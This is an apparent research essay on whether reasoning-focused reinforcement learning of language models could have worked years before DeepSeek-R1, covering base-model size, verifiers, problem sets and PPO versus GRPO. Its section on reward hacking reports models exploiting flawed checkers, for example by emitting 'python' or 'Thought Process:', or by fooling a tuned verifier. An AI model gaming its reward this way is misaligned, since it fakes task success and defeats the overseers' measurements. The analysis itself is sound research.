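Qwen2.5-7B is the better example of starting with easy problems. Over 32 runs, it averaged 0.3% on AIME 2024 before training, hardly better than blind guessing. After training on school and older competition problems, none of them from the 2024 exam, it averaged 15.6%. The near-zero starting score didn't prevent this gain, because the model could already solve 64.6% of MATH-500. The threshold applies to the problems a model trains on, and the skill must then carry over to harder ones, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B but not for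 Mistral-7B.

### Sweeps over model size

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that before building R1-Zero, the team tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, DeepSeek's main validation test. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves and did not become more accurate. The team then tried models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, which improved substantially. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model and advised others to use large ones.

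One result in the same paper doesn't fit this advice very well. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while the ordinary chat version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. The 2025 scores are especially useful because Alibaba released the model in August 2024 and the exam took place the following February, so the base model can't have seen the questions.

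One 7-billion-parameter model failed, while another, Qwen2-Math, tripled the score of its chat version. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek doesn't name the model that failed or give its scores. The failed model may also have made large gains on easier tests, as Mistral-7B did, and DeepSeek may not have counted them because it was looking at AIME. The most natural explanation for the difference is that Qwen2-Math had been trained on far more mathematics.

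TinyZero, a small open replication by Jiayi Pan and colleagues from January 2025, found a much lower size threshold on a much simpler task. Pan's group trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The smallest model guessed an answer and stopped, while the larger ones learned to try combinations, check them and revise. Countdown requires only simple arithmetic, so this result is weak evidence about competition mathematics, but it does suggest that the minimum model size depends on the task.

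The sweep by Zeng and colleagues is the most complete. Every model used the same hyperparameters and about 8,000 training problems, and each cell gives the score before and after training:

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024, average of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% → 79.2% | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
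| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 39.6% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6% → 92.0% | 43.6% → 70.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7% → 49.5% | 15.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.7% → 74.4% | 29.6% → 59.0% | 0.1% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2% → 91.7% | 64.6% → 78.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5% → 90.2% | 63.6% → 80.2% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6% → 94.4% | 65.4% → 80.2% | 3.4% → 14.2% |
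| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9% → 95.9% | 68.6% → 82.4% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly score higher after training, but size predicts very little across families. The trained Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 34.4% on MATH-500, more than Llama-3.1-8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters, and more than twice as much as Mistral-7B. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, far more than the dense 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained successfully, but its 5.2% on MATH suggests that size alone would not have made it strong enough.

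The "before" columns tend to understate what the base models could do. Shao and colleagues measured DeepSeek-Math-7B's base model at 36.2% on the full MATH test, whereas it starts at 19.4% here. If the higher figure is closer to what the model could do with a good prompt, the 20-point gain shrinks to three or four points. One possible explanation for why GRPO added so little to that model in early 2024 was that Shao and colleagues had first trained it to imitate written solutions. Zeng and colleagues used the same algorithm without that step, and the model reached only 39.6%, compared with 51.7% for Shao and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues used far fewer questions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it makes the imitation stage a less likely explanation and the 7-billion-parameter base model a more likely one.

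No one seems to have published a run of this recipe on a large base model from 2020 to 2022. The nearest evidence comes from Mistral-7B and from Havrilla and colleagues' work with Llama 2, which rose from 3–5% on GSM8K to 31–41% without a prior imitation stage. Both models are small and were trained on short word problems.

### Models the size of GPT-2

OpenAI's Noam Brown said in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that a pre-trained model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it. He said of trying the approach on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, "I don't think it would have gotten you almost anything". He compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess, which won't help however long the pigeon thinks. He also said that reasoning models could have come earlier than they did. The podcast's hosts guessed in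 their notes that GPT-3 would also have been too weak and that OpenAI needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o first, but they call this an untested hypothesis.

Zelikman and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-2 couldn't start STaR's loop even on addition, which supports Brown. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, published nanochat, a hobbyist project that trains models of this size. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes it as a full ChatGPT-style system that a person can train for as little as $100. Its last stage is reinforcement learning on GSM8K. According to the comments in a copy of the training script posted by drixo, *chat_rl.py*, this stage simplifies GRPO to something close to Williams's original rule, with no penalty for drifting from a reference model and no limit on the size of an update. The weight of each answer is its reward minus the group's average. One run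 logged by sampathchanda (2025), in *Chat RL*, used sixteen answers per question and at most 256 tokens per answer.

*nanochat-d24* (2026) describes a version of nanochat trained on a single consumer graphics card. It has 1.38 billion parameters, compared with about 1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2. The base model scored 0.0% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised the score to 10.2%, and 300 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 16.5%.

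The middle number, 10.2%, matters most. At a pass rate of 0.0%, sixteen rollouts contain no successes to reinforce, but at 10.2% they contain at least one about 82% of the time, if the pass rate is even across problems. Imitation raised the pass rate enough for outcome rewards to work, and those rewards then added six points. So a narrow gain is possible at GPT-2's size, although nanochat's training data is much more recent than GPT-2's. The model solves one grade-school problem in six, in at most 256 tokens, so it is not a counterexample to Brown, who was talking about long thinking on hard problems.

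Getting a weak model started by imitation may also limit how much it improves later. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short written solutions for 100 or 500 steps, then ran reinforcement learning on each version and on the original base model. The fine-tuned versions started well ahead, but the base model overtook them in both accuracy and answer length. The version with 500 steps ended up furthest behind, and late in training it checked its work and enumerated cases less often. An experimenter in 2021 would have faced an awkward choice. GPT-J or GPT-2 needed examples to get started, but the only solutions then available in bulk were short human ones, which teach a model to keep its own solutions short.

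Strict format rules also hurt weak models. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any answer that wasn't in a marked box, Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew much longer and the training collapsed. Many of its early correct answers were in the wrong format, so the rule penalized them. An older base model would have needed a checker that was lenient about format.

### Size or reading matter

Zeng and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' advantage over Mistral-7B to their pre-training data. Alibaba used a lot of synthetic data (text written by other models) to pre-train Qwen2.5, and the researchers think this is why its base models already follow instructions and reflect on their own work.

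To measure such habits, they adapted a scheme from Gandhi and colleagues' *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). GPT-4o read the models' answers to olympiad problems and marked whether each one checked a result, backtracked from a failed approach, set subgoals, or enumerated possibilities. (Gandhi and colleagues' own list has backward chaining, working back from the goal, instead of enumeration.) Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these habits from the beginning and barely changed during training. Mistral-7B showed few of them at the start or the end.

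Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.2 model, each with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown. Qwen improved a great deal and Llama stalled. They then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed the reasoning habits they had listed, and after that it kept pace with Qwen under reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with right ones, so Llama had lacked these habits rather than knowledge of arithmetic. Further pre-training on mathematical web text, filtered for passages with these habits, had a similar effect.

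Some models seem to acquire habits such as checking and backtracking during reinforcement learning. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers with checking or backtracking rose from nearly zero to about half. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, checking and enumeration became three to four times as common. A share near zero may be enough to start with, since a policy gradient can amplify a rare behavior as long as it isn't absent. Mistral-Small was also released in January 2025, when the web was already full of text by chat assistants. It is unknown how much of the model's readiness came from that text.

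*OctoThinker* (2025) tested the same idea at a larger scale through "mid-training", an extra stage of pre-training on selected text. The researchers continued pre-training Llama 3.2 models on a large body of mathematical text, then applied reinforcement learning. This closed most of the gap to Qwen2.5 without changing the models' architecture or parameter count.

*DeepSeek-R1* comes close to conceding the threshold argument for its own model. It says that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge indirectly from answers written by OpenAI models in its web data. It also says that the mathematics and code in that data exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning traces, which lets it write plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

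DeepSeek presented the Qwen2-Math-7B run partly to answer the suspicion that V3-Base had learned from o1. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before OpenAI announced o1, so its training data can't have included any o1 output, including long reasoning traces. The data could still have included ordinary worked solutions by GPT-4, which people had been posting online since early 2023. A base model from 2021 would have had no output from either model in its training data.

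Good mathematical training text doesn't have to be written by other models, though. The best evidence is Minerva, which Google researchers presented in June 2022 in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues). They took PaLM, Google's general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters, and continued its pre-training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation, keeping the formulas intact. PaLM had scored 8.8% on MATH, and Minerva scored 33.6%. The version with 62 billion parameters, about a third of GPT-3's size, scored 27.6%.

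All that text was written before ChatGPT existed, mostly by people. So a model smaller than GPT-3 could reach a MATH score five times GPT-3's using data that was already on the web. PaLM had also seen more than twice as much general text as GPT-3, so a GPT-3 given the same extra training in 2020 might have scored somewhat lower. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that early base models were fundamentally too weak. The base models of 2020 were poor at mathematics, but a modest amount of extra pre-training could produce a much better one, and nobody tried this at that scale until Minerva.

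Minerva may have rarely checked or revised its reasoning. The scientific papers it was trained on present finished arguments and rarely show a failed approach being dropped for another. Forum discussions do show this, and Gandhi and colleagues found enough examples in mathematical web text to make a difference, but nobody has reported how often Minerva checked or revised its work.

### How far to trust gains on Qwen

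Much of the published evidence that small models can learn to reason comes from Qwen2.5, and two findings from 2025 make that evidence harder to interpret.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so training must have drawn out an ability the model already had. The researchers suggest that this ability was reasoning in program code, which Qwen2.5-Math does often and well.

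The same model scored 69.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, so a gain of 20 or 30 points from a low starting score mostly reflects how badly the prompt suited the model. Such a gain isn't evidence that the method could have improved a base model from 2021, which could not have scored 69% with any prompt.

The other finding is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen much of the MATH-500 test in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, it reproduced none. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards stopped working and only correct ones gave steady improvement.

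So I would put little weight on Qwen's MATH-500 results in the table above, and more on Qwen2-Math-7B's AIME 2025 result, because that exam came out after the base model.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model's reach

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve given many tries, then a weak base model limits how good the trained model can become. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with their trained versions by the share of problems each solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained versions solve more when $k$ is small, but on several mathematics tests the base models catch up and then pass them once $k$ reaches the tens or hundreds.

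Zeng and colleagues found the reverse for Mistral-Small-24B. Averaged over AIME 2024 and another American school contest, the trained model scored 13 to 30 points higher than its base model at every number of attempts $k$ up to 128. When they trained it on the hard problem set, its success rate with one attempt eventually exceeded the base model's with eight.

The measure is part of the problem, because uniform blind guessing on AIME would find the correct answer at least once in 128 tries about 12% of the time. A base model whose answers vary more therefore gets some credit for luck. The choice of model probably matters too. Mistral-Small began with almost no checking or backtracking, so it had more room to expand the range of problems it could solve than a model that already did both.

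Even on the more pessimistic reading, reinforcement learning can help a lot with problems the base model rarely solves. A model that went from finding the right answer once in a hundred tries to finding it most of the time would become useful to someone without an answer key. But the pessimistic reading also implies that a model that never solves competition problems in hundreds of tries won't learn to solve them through reinforcement learning, which would rule out GPT-3 for anything like AIME.

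### Where the older models stood

MATH scores give a rough way to place the older models, by finding the model in Zeng and colleagues' sweep that started from a similar score:

| Older model | MATH score | Closest start in the sweep | That model after training (MATH-500, AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 5.2% | Mistral-7B v0.1, 4.2% | 15.8%, 0.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 13.5% | Llama-3.1-8B, 13.6% | 23.0%, 0.2% |
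| Minerva 540B, June 2022 | 33.6% | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 29.6% | 59.0%, 4.2% |
| GPT-4, trained by August 2022 | 52.9% | Mistral-Small-24B, 43.6% | 70.6%, 13.1% |

The matches probably overstate the older models' strength. Most of the older scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the sweep's starting scores came from plainer prompts, which lower base models' scores. GPT-4's score is also for the finished assistant, not its base model. But the sweep may understate what reinforcement learning can add, because it used only 8,000 problems and short runs. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B for over 10,000 steps on a broader set of questions, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 27.2% in the sweep.

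GPT-3 was clearly too weak for a jump in reasoning, though it could very likely have made a narrow gain on school word problems, as Mistral-7B did. Llama 2 was not much stronger in this respect, despite arriving three years later, which matters because it was the model outsiders could download. If a university group had run the recipe on Llama 2 in the summer of 2023, the model would probably have improved on GSM8K but still failed at competition problems. To get further, the group would first have had to repeat Minerva's extra pre-training on mathematics.

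GPT-4 was almost certainly strong enough for reinforcement learning to work. Lightman and colleagues' version scored 69.6% on MATH-500 by majority vote, so a policy gradient would have had many correct solutions to reinforce. The base model also didn't need a long imitation stage before it could write usable solutions.

Minerva is hard to judge because the two models most like it improved by different amounts. Qwen2.5-1.5B doubled its MATH-500 score, though contamination may account for some of that. DeepSeek-Math-7B is the fairer comparison, since it started at 36.2% with a good prompt and Minerva scored 33.6%. It reached 39.6% in the sweep and 51.7% with Shao and colleagues' longer training. Minerva was about eighty times larger than DeepSeek-Math-7B, and within the Qwen family the larger models improved more. If size helps once the training data is good, Google had a base model in mid-2022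 that could have supported more than a narrow gain, at about the time OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

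## Checkable problems and cheap verifiers

Even if Google or OpenAI had a strong enough base model in mid-2022, training it the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero would also have required thousands of hard questions with known answers and a program that could mark millions of attempts.

### How a program marks an answer

Grading usually starts with extracting the final answer from its box, so a model that reasons correctly but gives its answer in a sentence gets no reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the extraction method alone can shift a MATH score by up to ten points.

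The program then compares the extracted answer with the known one. The simplest method checks whether the two strings match, but it fails when the same number is written in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of seven islands that each hold treasure with probability 1/5. The chance that exactly four do is 448/15625. A model gave the same number as a decimal, 0.028672, and the checker rejected it.

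A symbolic algebra program such as SymPy avoids that error by parsing both answers as mathematics and testing whether they are equal, but it doesn't take the question into account. Huang, Zeng and colleagues note in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) that rules often fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) likewise traces most wrong rejections to ordinary words in the answer or the key. Results also vary with the checker's settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the originals. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a small percentage error.

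For code, the verifier runs the model's solution on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This check tends to err by accepting wrong solutions rather than rejecting correct ones. For example, a sorting function that drops repeated numbers passes every test in which no number repeats. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, after which pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

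The last method is to show a language model the response and the reference answer and ask whether they agree. This handles differences in units and wording, but the judge can make strange mistakes. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards*, the problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. The judge accepted a response that miscopied the sum and ended in a row of empty boxes.

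### How much the errors matter

Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The baseline in a policy gradient cancels whatever the two have in common, so learning depends on the difference:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the errors are random, they multiply the training signal by $J$, and at $J=0$ the signal vanishes. Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers. That gives a $J$ of roughly 0.86, which weakens the signal only slightly.

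The judge that accepted the empty boxes did much worse. On 500 problems, it accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 right ones. Those counts put the judge's $J$ below 0.04 no matter how many of the 500 answers were correct, so it would have been nearly useless as a reward.

Models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. The Llama result is probably the better guide to an older model, because some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. A checker that misses 14% is still well below the noise level at which Llama collapsed.

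Huang and colleagues also found that rule-based checkers wrongly reject more correct answers as models get stronger and problems get harder. A 2022 model writing short solutions to easier problems would have been affected less than R1-Zero was. Better checking helps today's models only a little. When Huang and colleagues had a small language model reconsider every answer the rules rejected, Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

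Rule-based checks also take little compute. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they use no GPU memory, although they ran slowly enough that DeepSeek overlapped them with sampling. Software engineering was the exception, because evaluations took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 improved less on them.

### Reward hacking

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous than random errors, which mostly slow learning down. They allow *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the checker instead of doing the task better. In another experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

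The standard tool of 2022 and 2023, a reward model trained on human preferences, was a poor substitute for an answer key. Someone comparing two long solutions to a competition problem can easily see which one reads better, but has to solve the problem to know which one is right. The reward model learns to imitate those judgments, including their flaws. Over a long training run, the model being trained learns to exploit those flaws, as it does with any trained verifier.

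DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3 instead of people to choose the better answer in each pair. When DeepSeek trained a language model with this reward model, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning.

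Judges that compare answers with a reference are open to the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve responses that opened that way. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't prevent this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier until it was clearly more accurate than the off-the-shelf original, but the language model learned to fool it during training. The average score peaked at 55.6%, compared with 57.3% using the untuned verifier.

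Fixed rules can be hacked too if they test the wrong thing. On a logic benchmark that asked for a general rule but checked only the resulting labels, models learned to list the labels instead of giving a rule. Competition problems with whole-number answers leave very little to exploit in this way, and they were available from the start.

### Training without a verifier

Recent work suggests that the answer key matters more than the checker. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, have the model write only its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$. They then append the known answer $y^*$ and use the probability that the model gives it as the reward:

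$$R = \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)$$

Zhou and colleagues reward a line of reasoning with the probability that the model then gives the reference answer. If only one string counts as correct, this probability equals the average reward the model would earn if it answered many times from the same reasoning and each answer was marked. They prove that the resulting update is never noisier than the ordinary one, which relies on sampling and marking answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that includes law and history, their method raised Qwen3-1.7B's base model from 33.3% to 46.9%, and training with a model as verifier raised it to 47.0%. Like exact matching, the method can fail to reward a correct answer written in a different form from the key. Reasoning that leads the model to write 0.028672 earns little if the key has 448/15625, which is the same number.

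None of this required a new kind of hardware or model, so a group in 2021 could have used it if checking had been the obstacle. Checking answers without an answer key is much harder. The usual approach is to sample many answers to each problem and treat the most common one as correct. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were still correct. Even when the majority answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward.

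In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence and found that scores rose and then fell with every method. They argue that such rewards only strengthen what the model already prefers, which helps while its confident answers are mostly right. On a full-sized training set, even the most stable versions collapsed by about step 1,000, a tenth of the length of R1-Zero's run. These rewards are safer on a small set of test questions. They also saw steadier progress when the reward came from tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find.

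### The questions R1-Zero trained on

R1-Zero therefore depended on questions with known answers. *DeepSeek-R1* lists these for the reasoning part of its training:

| Subject | Questions | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation |
| Competitive programming | 17,000 | A program that passes hidden tests |
| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options |
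| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number |

DeepSeek also used 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects. The mathematics ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, but DeepSeek left out proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. The science questions are the weakest part. They have four options, so sixteen blind guesses include at least one correct answer 99% of the time, and training almost always has an answer to reinforce, however bad the reasoning. Some of the logic puzzles came from programs that can generate an unlimited supply, and researchers could have written such programs at any time.

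DeepSeek says that its mathematics training prompts came only from competitions held before 2023, a limit it set to keep test questions out of the training data. The problems therefore existed by the end of 2022, though they may not have been collected by then.

### What others had collected by then

| Collection | Released | Training problems | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 7,500 | High-school competitions |
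| APPS | May 2021 | 5,000 | Coding exercises and contests |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | About 7,500 | Grade-school arithmetic |
| CodeContests | February 2022 | About 13,000 | Programming contests |
| NuminaMath | July 2024 | About 860,000 | School exercises to olympiads |

In programming, then, the public collections of early 2022 were already about as large as DeepSeek's, even allowing for some overlap between APPS and CodeContests. Tests were harder to find than problems, because contest sites don't publish theirs. DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test inputs for 7,655 contest problems used to prepare data for R1. It then discarded any test that known correct solutions failed and kept those that known incorrect solutions failed. No language model in 2021 could have written the generators reliably, but programmers could have.

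Mathematics had a shortage of hard problems. MATH contained fewer than a third as many competition problems as DeepSeek used, and GSM8K was far too easy to make up the difference. No single contest could have made it up either, since all the AIME papers from 1983 to 2022 together contain fewer than 1,000 questions. The shortage is presumably why Lightman and colleagues trained on most of MATH's test problems in 2023. NuminaMath is more than a hundred times the size of MATH's training set, but language models wrote nearly half of it, and only about 150,000 of its problems are labeled as olympiad problems.

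But collecting enough problems to match DeepSeek's 26,000 would not have taken much work. If finding, transcribing and checking a problem takes fifteen minutes, the 18,500 that MATH lacked would take about 4,600 hours, or a little over two years of one person's work. OpenAI paid for some 800,000 step labels for the same 2023 project. No large collection existed because nobody had made it a priority, and there was little reason to while short runs on GSM8K were giving small gains.

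### How few problems are enough

It's also not clear that anyone needed 26,000 problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated to fill each batch. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on all 7,500 MATH problems instead raised it to 75.4%. One problem that worked well was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, though the correct answer, the cube root of 2048, is closer to 12.7. The untrained model could already do nearly all of the steps in the solution.

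Most of that gain had little to do with the problem. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with 929725, a number the model essentially never produced, the score still reached 64.4%. It reached 63.4% with no outcome reward, only a term that encourages varied wording. So about ten points came from rewarding the right answer, and most of the rest was ability the model already had. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had less untapped ability, rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with one problem and to 43.2% with 1,209, so the supply of problems was not what limited it.

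*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a few training examples can be enough. The argument assumes that earlier training has given the model some ability to reason, but it is uncertain whether the models of 2020 and 2021 had that ability.

The one-problem runs are more useful as evidence about repetition. A run as long as R1-Zero's on MATH's training problems alone would have used each one about 44 times, and Singh and colleagues had seen signs of overfitting after far fewer passes over a smaller set. Wang and colleagues trained their model on a single problem about 1,000 times per step, and it took some 1,400 steps to overfit. By the end, its reasoning on that problem was multilingual gibberish, but its answers to the test questions were still readable and accurate. Repetition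 therefore seems to cause much less overfitting with policy gradients than with imitation, at least with a Qwen model.

Harder problems help once a model can solve the easy ones, but it is difficult to isolate how much. For Qwen2.5-7B the gain was small. Huang and colleagues used a much larger and harder set of problems than Zeng and colleagues, and with rule-based checking the average score rose only from 53.2% to 55.0%, with no gain on AIME. Bigger models may benefit more. Qwen2.5-32B scored much higher on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek's longer run on a broader set than after Zeng and colleagues' training. But Zeng and colleagues had already raised the model's score sixfold with problems that had all been public since 2021. A laboratory with a strong base model in 2022 could therefore have seen a large effect using public problems, and then had good reason to collect more.

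## Whether new reinforcement learning algorithms were needed

A laboratory with a strong base model and enough public problems would still have needed a training algorithm. DeepSeek used GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in early 2024. Before that, most reinforcement learning on language models used PPO, which dates from 2017 and builds on the rule Williams published in 1992. If GRPO was essential, its late arrival alone would explain most of the delay.

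### REINFORCE and PPO

Williams's rule, REINFORCE, gives each answer a single weight, the reward minus a baseline, and applies it to every token. This is simple but noisy, and REINFORCE had a poor reputation in language research. Ahmadian and colleagues cite seven papers from 2016 to 2022 as evidence that it is too noisy when a model must choose from a whole vocabulary. They argue that a pre-trained model avoids this problem because it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step.

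PPO reduces the noise by giving each token its own weight. It trains a second network, the *value network*, which reads a partial answer $s_t$ and predicts the reward that the finished answer will earn, $V(s_t)$. *VinePPO* (2024) explains that this network usually starts as a copy of the language model, or of the reward model if there is one, with the output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. A token's weight, or *advantage*, comes from how the prediction changes:

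$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later events count.

Suppose the value network predicts 0.3 before a token and 0.5 after it. With $\lambda=0$, the token's weight is +0.2, regardless of what happens later. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the weight is the final reward minus 0.3, which is +0.7 if the answer is right and −0.3 if it is wrong. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) derives this result in general. Low values of $\lambda$ reduce noise but require an accurate value network. At $\lambda=1$, PPO is essentially REINFORCE with a learned baseline for each position.

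PPO also *clips* its updates. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ (usually 20%) since the answers were sampled, the objective stops rewarding further increases. This keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much.

### GRPO

GRPO keeps the clipping and drops the value network. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the others:

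$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two are right, they get +1 each and the wrong ones get −1. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. As in REINFORCE, every token in an answer gets the same weight.

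Using a model's other answers as the baseline was not new in 2024. Ahmadian and colleagues describe *REINFORCE leave-one-out*, a 2019 method by Kool and colleagues that subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. In the example above, this method gives weights of +1 and −0.33, which are GRPO's numerators multiplied by 4/3. Apart from that constant, the weights differ only because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

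That division changes which questions count most. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. REINFORCE pushes the model in the direction $\nabla p$, on average. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO's direction in large groups is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

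Compared with REINFORCE, this increases the weight of a question with a 1% pass rate about fivefold relative to one with a 50% pass rate. With groups of sixteen answers, the increase is only about twofold, because most groups for a question with a 1% pass rate contain no right answer.

### DeepSeek's comparison

*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO software, but nearly matched GRPO with $\lambda$ at 1.0. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because PPO needs this tuning and requires training a second network about as large as the model.

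*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the default of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout the task and their total is noisy. A mathematics answer earns only one reward, at the end. With $\lambda=0.95$, the direct effect of that reward on a token's weight shrinks by 5% for every token in between. It falls to 0.6% of its full size a hundred tokens before the end, and to effectively zero a thousand tokens before the end.

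The reward can still reach early tokens indirectly if the value network learns which partial answers tend to succeed. But with the same $\lambda$, the network's training targets pass information back only about twenty tokens at a time. This is a minor handicap for a solution of a hundred tokens but a serious one for an answer of several thousand.

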